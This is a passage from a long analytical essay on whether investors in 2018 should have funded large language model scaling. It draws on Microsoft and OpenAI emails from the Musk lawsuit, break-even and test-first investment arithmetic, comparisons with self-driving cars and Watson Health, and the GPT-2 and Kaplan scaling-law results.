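Several executives worried about what would happen if Microsoft said no. Scott expected OpenAI to go to Amazon and criticize Azure as it left. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitors. He wrote that before walking away, Microsoft should be convinced that OpenAI would not produce valuable intellectual property that gave its cloud partner a unique advantage. This was a sensible test, but the executives had little evidence to apply it with. Shum was relying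 on a visit a year earlier, and Nadella admitted that he did not know what the research was. Even without hindsight, a critic can fairly say that Microsoft should have found out more before deciding. Microsoft did not fund the expansion, and OpenAI took the Dota work to Google.

### What OpenAI was offering

Nobody had offered Microsoft a language model when it refused Altman's request. GPT-1 came out five months after the January discussion. OpenAI had published the sentiment neuron in April 2017, but the request did not depend on it. Sherwood News ends its story by noting that OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five years after these emails, which makes the refusal look like a missed chance to own ChatGPT.

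OpenAI's leaders expected to reach AGI mainly by another route. During the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published a collection that includes their emails from the period. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that large computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he thought that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and in July he wrote that there was reason to believe AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Despite this strong belief in compute, he expected to find the right algorithm by having programs compete in simulations, and thought that several key ideas were still missing. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was badly wrong. In January 2018, the month of Microsoft's discussion, Brockman told Musk that self-play, in which programs improve by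 competing with each other, was the credible path, and cited Dota and Go as proof.

An executive who accepted all of this would have been right that compute was important but mostly wrong about what to use it for. The money might still have been well spent, because OpenAI could have moved the same researchers and computers from games to text, which would have benefited a partner with rights to all its research. In that sense, Microsoft passed up an early stake in the lab that went on to make GPT-3. It got another chance eighteen months later, before GPT-3 existed.

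### Musk's estimate of the cost

Musk had put far more of his own money into OpenAI than any Microsoft executive had, and by the end of 2018 he was more pessimistic than they were. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that he donated under $45 million to the nonprofit, less than half of what everybody else gave. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after its other leaders refused to give him control or to merge with Tesla. On December 26 he wrote to them that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind was 0 percent, "Not 1%". He wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," and said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

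Musk was right that donations would not be enough for OpenAI, which eventually raised many billions, but he overestimated how much it needed immediately. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 after a single $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and Branwen estimates that its training cost less than 1 percent of that. Musk's email also shows that believing in scale was not necessarily a reason to fund OpenAI. He thought a bet of a few hundred million dollars on a small laboratory would fail because he believed AI needed enormous resources. He may not have been impartial, since he had argued that Tesla was the better place for the work.

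Even then, language was only one of OpenAI's projects. Nine days earlier, Altman had begun an update to Musk with a last Dota tournament and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He then reported fast progress on language and said he hoped OpenAI's models could write short stories and hold a good dialogue the following year.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Meanwhile, OpenAI was becoming an organization that companies could invest in. Microsoft learned in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, and Scott wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He testified in 2026 that he had dinner with Altman later in 2018 and heard that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new kind of company that would limit its investors' profits. One investor was Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member who had also donated to OpenAI.

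The fullest statement of Microsoft's reasons from the time is an email Scott sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on June 12, 2019. A heavily redacted copy is public as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive of OpenAI and Google's laboratories when they were competing over games. He began to take them more seriously when they used the infrastructure built for that work to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

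Scott's main example was BERT, the model Google released in October 2018. Google had published the design, but Microsoft needed about six months to train the largest version itself because its computing systems were not good enough. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott reported that Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that evening, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that the email explained why he wanted to make the investment.

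Scott could not have written this in January 2018, because BERT did not exist. By the time he wrote it, he had seen a language model improve a competitor's products. This was new evidence that lower loss leads to useful abilities, and a kind that large companies find hard to ignore. But in the legible parts of the email, he did not forecast what a model a hundred times larger would do, or mention GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. He argued that Microsoft had fallen behind Google, which he could have done without believing the scaling hypothesis.

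Scott and Hood made much the same case that month in a memo asking Microsoft's board for $1 billion. GeekWire described the memo during the trial. Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own program without OpenAI would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would teach Microsoft how to build computers for the most advanced AI. Although he had objected in 2018 that OpenAI only used up GPUs, by 2019 its heavy use of them, on the right terms, was part of the attraction.

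### The terms of the investment

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on July 22, 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the money went to OpenAI's new for-profit arm, that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, and that the two companies would develop supercomputers together. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, received a license to sell products based on its technology, and could invest a second billion dollars. Because Microsoft had put in 85 percent of the new arm's capital, it could also veto major decisions.

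| | Request of August 2017 | Investment of July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Beating human teams at Dota 2 | AI research in general, by then including GPT-2 |
| Amount | About $300 million of computing at list prices | $1 billion, with an option for another $1 billion |
| Financial prospect | A loss of about $150 million | Anything from nothing to a capped return of about $20 billion |
| What Microsoft would get | Publicity and a joint research team | Exclusive cloud supply, a commercial license and a veto |

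The cap is the least certain of these terms. The $20 billion figure comes from Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, a little-known compilation that cites a court order. Fortune (2023), repeating earlier reports, put the cap for the first investors at about 100 times their money, or $100 billion for Microsoft. The lower figure is probably right for Microsoft, because the caps Ithildin lists for its investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023 ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion) add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents gave the same total as its target return.

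If the only possible outcomes were $20 billion and nothing, the investment would have broken even at a one-in-twenty chance of success, or a somewhat higher chance after allowing for years of waiting. Hood did not see the cap as much of a sacrifice, writing on July 14 that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing than from any capped return. An ordinary investor did not have this second way to profit.

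### Reasons given under oath

Nadella gave another reason years later, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He said that he and Scott had driven the decision because they thought OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models, the GPT line, was more promising than other approaches. This is plausible, since GPT-2 was already out, but he said it after ChatGPT had made it the obvious reason to give. Neither the legible text of Scott's email nor the passages GeekWire quotes from the board memo support it directly. The redacted pages might, but until they are public, Microsoft's fear of falling behind Google is much better documented than any early faith in GPT.

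The evidence that Gates objected is Nadella's recollection, in the same deposition, that Gates had wanted Microsoft to "just do our own" AI work instead of betting so much on OpenAI. If Nadella remembered correctly, Gates, one of the two people Scott had addressed his warning to, accepted that AI mattered and still opposed the investment.

Testifying in May 2026, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. He said Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without. He added that the return could just as easily have been zero. This emphasis on risk helped Microsoft's defense, and he exaggerated when he described OpenAI as a laboratory that nobody else would fund. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the capital, other investors had put in roughly $180 million. But the terms agreed at the time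 support his point about risk. Microsoft's return was capped at 20 times its investment in 2019 and only six times in 2021 and 2023, which suggests that both sides saw the first investment as by far the riskiest.

### Who chose the documents

Musk's lawyers selected many of these exhibits to show that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission, and OpenAI published Musk's emails to show that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. Neither side was trying to prove whether anyone could have foreseen the returns to scaling, so they are less likely to have deliberately selected documents on that question. But the lawyers also had little reason to release emails in which Microsoft's engineers discussed that question.

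Documents released later could still change this account. The first public version of Zander's August 2017 email hid the figures, and the $150 million loss became public only during the trial. Confino (2024) explained in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* that Scott's 2019 email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Most of the email's four pages are still blacked out. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found against Musk in May 2026 and the court dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The verdict did not settle why Microsoft had invested.

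This evidence also comes from a single company, which eventually invested. Musk sued Microsoft because it had become OpenAI's largest investor. A company that turned OpenAI down in 2018 and never reconsidered would not have been sued, and its emails would probably still be private. It is therefore hard to know whether other investors had better reasons than Microsoft for refusing, or whether they considered funding OpenAI at all.

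## Whether a rational investor in 2018 should have spent more

Microsoft's emails show why it hesitated, but whether hesitating was a mistake depends on the odds, the price and the potential payoff as they looked at the time. OpenAI's later success is weak evidence either way, because sensible investors turn down many investments that later succeed. In 1999 the venture capital firms Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) points out that the search business was already crowded and that Google might well have failed. Bessemer, another venture firm, turned Google down, and has done so well since that it publishes a joking list of the great companies it rejected.

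### The break-even probability

A bet breaks even on average when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff equals the cost. The break-even probability is therefore

*p* = *C* / *V*

Here *C* is the amount the investor stands to lose and *V* is the payoff they keep. With $1 billion at stake and a payoff of $20 billion, roughly the terms Microsoft accepted in 2019, the break-even chance of success *p* is 5 percent. An investor who could afford the loss should have accepted if the chance of success was higher than that, and otherwise refused.

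Delay and extra costs both raise the break-even probability. If the $20 billion took ten years to arrive and the investor could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, it would be worth only $7.7 billion at the start, and the break-even probability would be 13 percent. If the project turned out to need $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the probability would be 25 percent even without the delay.

Nobody in 2018 could calculate the chance that scaling would pay off. Kerr and colleagues use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can work out the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds and even the possible outcomes may be unclear. Scaling was a case of uncertainty. Still, it is easier to judge whether a chance is better than one in twenty than to put an exact number on it.

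The bet broke even at a 5 percent chance of success, and reasonable estimates in 2018 fell on both sides of that. If an investor gave each of the three links between a larger model and a profit a 27 percent chance, the whole chain had a 2 percent chance, and the investor should have refused. At 37 percent for each link, the chain reached 5 percent. Nobody could have shown in 2018 that 37 was right and 27 wrong. The ten-point gap is also about the size of the average effect that Fischhoff measured, so hindsight alone could make a correct refusal look like an error.

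### Paying for a test first

An investor can pay for an experiment before deciding whether to commit the whole sum. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) describe a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion. On average it is worth $10 million, so funding it outright loses $1 million. Suppose the founders can first run an experiment with a one-in-ten chance of a good result. A good result raises the chance of success to 10 percent, and a bad one lowers it to zero, so the overall chance is still 1 percent. But the investor now spends the $11 million only after a good result, when the startup is worth $100 million on average. That is a gain of $89 million one time in ten, so the experiment is worth running at any price below $8.9 million. It is worth this much because nine times out of ten a bad result saves the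 investor $11 million.

The same reasoning applies to a large language model. In an illustrative case, an investor gives a $1 billion project a 2 percent chance of success, success would pay $20 billion, and a test costs $10 million.

| What the investor does | Chance of spending the $1 billion | Chance that the project then succeeds | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $1 billion at once | 100% | 2% | Loss of $0.60 billion |
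| Runs a perfect test first | 2% | 100% | Gain of $0.37 billion |
| Runs a test that catches 80% of true successes, with 20% false alarms | 21% | 7.5% | Gain of $0.10 billion |
| Runs a test that catches 80% of true successes, with 40% false alarms | 41% | 3.9% | Loss of $0.10 billion |

With a perfect test, the investor goes ahead only 2 percent of the time and then makes $19 billion after costs. The average gain is 0.02 × $19 billion, or $380 million, minus $10 million for the test. So the investor could pay up to $380 million for a perfect test without losing money on average.

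Real tests make mistakes. In this example, projects that would fail are 49 times as common as projects that would succeed, so most projects that pass even a fairly good test will still fail. If 20 percent of doomed projects pass, only 7.5 percent of all passing projects will succeed, but that is above the break-even probability of 5 percent, so going ahead is still profitable on average. If 40 percent of doomed projects pass, the figure falls to 3.9 percent, and an investor who trusts the test loses money on average. The gain disappears when about 30 percent of doomed projects pass. Above that rate, an investor who did this arithmetic beforehand would skip the test, since even a good result would not justify spending the $1 billion.

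The test's quality therefore matters far more than its price. Doubling the price to $20 million costs the investor only $10 million, while doubling the false alarm rate from 20 to 40 percent costs about $200 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe the extreme case, in which the chance of success is the same whatever the experiment's result, so the investor learns nothing from it.

Suppose the 2 percent combines an 80 percent chance that loss will keep falling, a 25 percent chance that lower loss will bring useful abilities, and a 10 percent chance that the investor will then make the $20 billion. The first figure is high because Baidu's researchers had already found that loss fell along long, fairly straight lines. A training run that proved loss would keep falling would raise the chance of success only to 2.5 percent, half of what the investor needs, so a test of loss alone would not justify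 the investment. A run that also proved the model useful would raise the chance to 10 percent. A $10 million test of both would be worth about $0.19 billion on average, after paying for the test. Even an excellent laboratory experiment would be worth less than the perfect test in the table, because it could not show whether customers would pay or rivals would copy the model.

On these numbers, an investor should refuse to spend $1 billion at once but should pay $10 million for a test of usefulness. The case for cheap experiments was therefore much stronger than the case for large runs. To argue that companies should have bet billions in 2018, a critic has to argue that people could see at the time that the chance of success was above the break-even probability. It is easier to argue that companies should have trained a series of larger models and tested each one on the same downstream tasks,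 because this requires only that the results would have been informative and that somebody would have acted on them.

Whether anyone would have spent more in 2018 depended on who was paying. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf warn that a project can pass its first test and still fail to raise money for the next stage, and that investors who fear this may not pay for the first test. OpenAI faced this risk in 2018. A donor who gave it $10 million for a larger language model had to wonder where the next $1 billion would come from, since a nonprofit cannot sell shares. Google and Microsoft could have paid for both stages themselves.

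### How cheap the tests were

The case for spending more looks strongest when the cost of training is compared with the budgets of large technology companies. In July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero, then the largest known training run, had cost about $10 million including preliminary runs. Google's research and development budget for 2017 was $16.6 billion, and Amazon's was $22.6 billion. A project of AlphaGo Zero's size would have cost Google 0.06 percent of its budget.

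*AI and Compute*, published two months earlier, gave a similar account. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Most neural network computing went into running finished models for users, so companies could move some chips from that work to training without buying more.

Carey estimated that the final AlphaGo Zero run would have cost an outsider $35 million at Google's public cloud prices, and Google about $3 million if its internal costs were a tenth of those prices. On the same assumptions, a training run the size of GPT-3, about twice as large as AlphaGo Zero's, would have cost an outsider about $70 million in 2018 and Google about $6 million. Nobody knew then that this was the size to aim for, but Google could have paid for several attempts at different sizes.

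For venture capital firms, the same test was expensive. American venture firms invested $22 billion in 2,749 companies in 2010, an average of $8 million each, according to figures in Kerr and colleagues. A single training run could have used up that average investment. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report an industry estimate that the cost of first testing an idea for an internet business had fallen from $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade, largely because startups could rent computers instead of buying them. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* that investment had shifted toward ideas whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. A venture firm that preferred a $50,000 test of a phone app to a $70 million test of a language model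 was making a sensible choice, so the charge of underinvestment applies mainly to the large technology companies.

Those companies could also have replied that any $10 million proposal would take only 0.06 percent of Google's budget, and that about 1,660 of them would take all of it. The low price shows that Google could afford the test, but not that the test was a better use of the money than other proposals.

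A manager who accepted the case for scaling could also fear that each successful test would only lead to a more expensive one, and that the company would be unable to afford the model that paid off. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, within roughly four years a single experiment would cost $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Google or Amazon. *On AI and Compute*, a commentary on the debate, noted that OpenAI's figures led some readers to expect huge advances and others to conclude the opposite.

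Companies stopped increasing their spending long before they reached the limit of what they could afford. According to *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a LessWrong post, the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. The post put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million to $12 million, so a shortage of money cannot explain why Google or Microsoft did not train something similar earlier. This is good evidence that they could have run more tests, though they may have had reasons to expect little from them.

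### What investors keep and what everybody else gets

The break-even probability depends on the payoff the investor keeps (the private return), which is usually a small part of the gain to everyone (the social return). The economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, innovators in American business captured only about 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper. They kept about 7 percent in the first year, and their extra profits then shrank by about 20 percent a year as patents expired, competitors copied the innovations or better products appeared. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

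If $20 billion were 2.2 percent of the total gain from a successful language model, the total would be about $900 billion. The break-even probability of the $1 billion bet would be about 0.1 percent for society as a whole, compared with 5 percent for the investor. At the 2 percent chance used above, the investor loses $0.6 billion on average, while society gains about $17 billion. At any chance between 0.1 and 5 percent, a company serves its shareholders by refusing the bet, but society gets less investment than it should.

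The 2.2 percent is an average over very different industries. Nordhaus contrasted weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and the benefits go to users, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let companies keep much more of the benefit. The calculation also leaves out any harm a new technology does. Someone who thinks more capable AI arriving two years sooner would have been dangerous would subtract that harm from the social return, and might conclude that companies were investing too much.

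In 2018 AI companies could often use their rivals' research without paying for it. Google, for example, published the designs of the Transformer and BERT, and its competitors used both. When laboratories publish their results, a company can wait for a rival to pay for a test of scaling and then copy whatever works. If every company waits, nobody runs the test, even though all of them would benefit from the result.

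Scale may have offered some protection from imitators, as Microsoft's trouble in copying BERT later suggested. Any competent laboratory could use a published idea, but only a few companies could afford the largest models. An investor in 2018 could therefore have hoped to keep a larger share of the gain from scaling than the average Nordhaus estimated for innovators. There was little evidence for this, since nobody had yet built a large business selling access to a language model.

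Investors also had the recent example of the internet boom of the late 1990s, when many people who were right that the internet would be important still lost money. Nordhaus estimated that if new internet and computer companies could have kept 90 percent of the gains from faster innovation, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At the shares innovators had kept in the past, their value should have risen by only $400 billion. Nordhaus suggested that part of the bubble might have come from investors overestimating how much the innovators would keep.

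The charge of underinvestment is therefore more convincing against governments than against companies. A public research agency can justify paying for an experiment without keeping the gain from it, and it can publish the result so that companies need not repeat the test. Branwen's complaint in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was very cheap by the standards of governments and armies is fair on this point. But a government would have found it as hard as a company to decide which experiments to fund.

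### Other bets of the time

In 2017, many people saw driverless cars as a better bet than language models. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, published that October, counted more than 160 deals between August 2014 and June 2017, with announced values totaling nearly $80 billion. It called the field "the leading edge for AI development" and expected investment in language processing and image recognition to follow. It reported a consensus that wide use of driverless cars was years rather than decades away.

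The $80 billion overstates what companies had spent on the technology. As 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017) pointed out, more than half of it was Qualcomm's planned $47 billion purchase of the chipmaker NXP. Another $15.3 billion was Intel's purchase of Mobileye. Without those two deals, the total was under $20 billion, still about a thousand times what GPT-3 would cost to train.

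Self-driving cars took much longer than investors had hoped. *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Hits a Bump in the Road* (Brasuell, 2022) cites a Bloomberg estimate that companies had spent about $75 billion developing the technology and had earned almost no revenue from it. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its robotaxi company, Cruise, from 2016 on. It stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would still need (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*).

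Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has done much better. By October 2026 its backers valued it at $126 billion (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). But the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Driverless cars looked like a costly mistake in 2022 and now look like a slow success, so whether a bet counts as a winner depends on when it is judged. Judgments about language models could change in the same way.

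An investor in 2018 could easily have thought IBM's Watson Health a safer choice than OpenAI, since it already had paying customers and OpenAI had none. IBM set up the business in 2015 to use AI to help hospitals and doctors analyze their data and, eventually, to transform cancer treatment. Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022) reported that IBM had spent roughly $4 billion on acquisitions for the business, which brought in about $1 billion a year but made no profit. Some customers complained that the products did not match the publicity. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell part of the business for a little over a quarter of what the acquisitions had cost.

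Even people who believed that more compute would improve AI had reason to spend it on something other than language. *AI and Compute* listed neural architecture search among the methods that had made much larger experiments possible. In this method, a program tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best. One such search trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days, which would have cost about $600,000 at the $1.15 per GPU-hour that Microsoft's executives quoted in 2017. The search used roughly 250 to 350 times as much compute as OpenAI attributed to the original Transformer.

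The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero took about 20,000 times as much compute as the original Transformer, and in 2017 Sam Altman asked Microsoft for about $300 million of computing for a program to play the video game Dota. Automated design and game-playing both remained useful areas of research, and researchers later applied reinforcement learning from the game programs to language models. But neither area led to an industry comparable to the one built on language models.

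An investor could also have believed in AI, spent heavily on it and still missed language models. According to a 2023 newspaper headline listed in the *'AI economics' directory* on Branwen's website, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, had spent $140 billion on AI "With Little to Show" and had missed the latest boom. That is far more than any amount OpenAI had requested by then, so SoftBank did not miss the boom for lack of money or enthusiasm for AI.

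### Whether anyone could have picked the winner

Defenders of investors in 2018 can argue that nobody could tell the winning bet from the others, and the history of venture capital supports them. Kerr and colleagues studied American startups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all the returns.

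Kerr and colleagues also obtained the private records of a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion. Its partners had scored each startup when they first invested in it. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in returns. The startups that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed. If experienced professionals could not rank the companies they had studied closely enough to fund, we can hardly expect an outsider in 2018 to have ranked language models above driverless cars.

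However, the records covered only startups that the firm had chosen to fund. Its partners may have been good at rejecting hopeless proposals and poor only at ranking the promising ones. The finding therefore helps defend investors who considered language models along with other plausible bets and chose wrongly. It does little to defend anyone who never considered them, or who, like Microsoft's executives in January 2018, decided without finding out what OpenAI's researchers were doing.

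Being unable to pick the winner is also a reason to run many small tests. Venture firms do this when they put a little money into many startups, stop funding most of them and invest more in the few that do well. Suppose a large company had 50 projects like the one in the table, each with an independent 2 percent chance of success. Perfect tests of all 50 would cost $500 million and have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one success worth $20 billion. If nobody could tell the bets apart, the company could justify refusing to put $1 billion into one of them, but not refusing to test them.

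Good tests cost more in some fields than in others. To find out whether a driverless car is useful, a company has to run a fleet on public roads for years, and even then a good demonstration may be misleading. Engineers could train a larger language model in weeks or months and try it on existing tests of reading and reasoning the same day. The larger versions of BERT had just passed a test of this kind. Even a research manager who wasn't convinced that language models would win could see that the next experiment would be quick, cost a few million dollars at most, and measure useful abilities as well as loss. By the end of 2018, that was a good reason for a company the size of Google to pay for a model ten times larger, but not yet a reason to spend $1 billion.

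## 2019 and 2020: what the scaling laws and GPT-3 showed

OpenAI's case for scaling in 2018 was based on a single model, GPT-1. In February 2019 the company published *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which compared four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the largest was GPT-2. The training text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well.

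Radford and colleagues gave the new models none of the labeled examples that GPT-1 had needed. They wrote the task into the text and let the model continue, for example by putting "TL;DR:" after a news article to get a summary. They also tested the models on standard collections of text from outside the training data:

| Test | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1.5 billion | Best earlier result |
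|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), accuracy | 46.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing noun in a children's book, accuracy | 87.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Newspaper text (Penn Treebank), perplexity | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 46.5 |
| Shuffled sentences (One Billion Word), perplexity | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 21.8 |

LAMBADA uses passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens, so a model that uses only the last few words does badly. Larger models did better on nearly everything. The One Billion Word collection was the exception to GPT-2's success, probably because its sentences are in random order, so earlier sentences don't help predict later ones.

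GPT-2 did poorly on tasks closer to those a product would perform, and Radford and colleagues called its performance "far from use-able" in practice. Its summaries scored 21.4 on a standard measure, against 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. It scored 11.5 BLEU translating French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It correctly answered 4.1 percent of the factual questions in one test, while systems that could look up documents answered 30 to 50 percent.

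OpenAI's researchers also had reasons for optimism about GPT-2. The smallest model had answered no more than 1 percent of the factual questions. They had removed non-English pages from the training text, so they were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all. It had learned from about 10 megabytes of French that slipped through the filter, roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used. An investor could now see that several abilities improved with model size, even though nobody had trained the models for them. But the largest model was only 13 times the size of the smallest, and none of the abilities was yet worth paying for.

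### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

A month after GPT-2's release, the computer scientist Richard Sutton used the history of AI to argue for relying on compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back. Simple, general methods that used far more compute eventually overtook these programs. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

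These examples have two weaknesses as evidence for an investor. Sutton picked them when he already knew which side had won, and he did not count the projects that used a lot of compute and failed. His argument also depends on computing getting cheaper every year, which is a reason to choose methods that can use more of it later, but not obviously a reason to spend heavily now, when waiting would make the same experiment cheaper.

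The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need vastly more compute. People also had to design a suitable network for most problems and collect and label its training data. Brooks thought it shortsighted to count only the effort that learning saves. He added that chips were improving more slowly and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs.

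Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam and the chipmaker Qualcomm, took a middle position that April. He argued that a model needs little built-in knowledge when it has enough data, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data is short. Go suits Sutton's argument because a program can generate unlimited games by playing itself, but there is no such supply of data for much of the real world.

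Welling's version replaced a dispute about history with a question that researchers could answer for each field. Language was a better candidate for scaling than robotics because it had an enormous supply of text that needed no labels. Brooks's point about network design soon looked weaker for language, since OpenAI used nearly the same design for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and applied it to dozens of tasks. His point about human effort is harder to dismiss. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) makes a similar argument about training text, which people had to write. Even Sutton has become unsure whether language models support his argument. Rogers (2026) quotes him as saying in September 2025 that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge."

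### Predicting large models from small ones

History could suggest that a larger model would do better, but a company deciding whether to pay for one needed to know by how much. In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, offered a way to estimate this from small, cheap models. Baidu's researchers had already found that error followed a power law as data grew, but they had searched for the best network at every size, including the expensive ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues fixed a rule for enlarging the network and fitted one formula to data and size together. Over most of the range, it comes down to

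ε(*m*, *n*) ≈ *an*^(−α) + *bm*^(−β) + *c*

Here *n* is the amount of data, *m* is the number of parameters, *c* is the error that no amount of either can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to each dataset. If a company enlarges only the model, the middle term shrinks toward zero and the error settles at a level that depends on the data. If it adds only data, the error settles at a level that depends on the size of the model.

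Rosenfeld and colleagues used small networks to predict the error of larger ones on six image collections and three language collections. Using networks with up to one-sixteenth of the full parameter count and one-eighth of the data, they predicted the error of the full version to within about 5 percent on the largest collections. This was good evidence that a company could forecast the return, measured as lower loss, before paying to train the larger model. But their largest language network had 41 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words, and success across a 16-fold increase in size didn't show that forecasts would hold across a thousandfold increase.

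### Kaplan's scaling laws

OpenAI's researchers covered a much wider range. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published that January, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found three power laws:

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

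*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters (excluding those that represent individual words), *D* the number of tokens in the training data, and *C* the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Each law holds only when nothing else limits performance. The compute law also assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and amount of training.

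| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |

Loss fell as slowly under these laws as under Baidu's, though the required increase in data was smaller than the 20,000 times implied by Baidu's word models. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, a July 2020 blog post, concluded pessimistically that each further step down in loss would take ten times the data and compute.

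The scaling laws held over about eight orders of magnitude of compute and six of parameters. The proportions of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel with loss on web text. The type of network still made a difference, since an older kind of recurrent network predicted words near the start of a passage as well as a Transformer did but fell behind on later ones.

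Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, because the exponent for data is higher than the one for parameters. The explanation is that the part of the loss that came from stopping early fell quickly with further training, with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for size. A little more training therefore removed most of it, and the rest of the added compute was better used to make the model larger.

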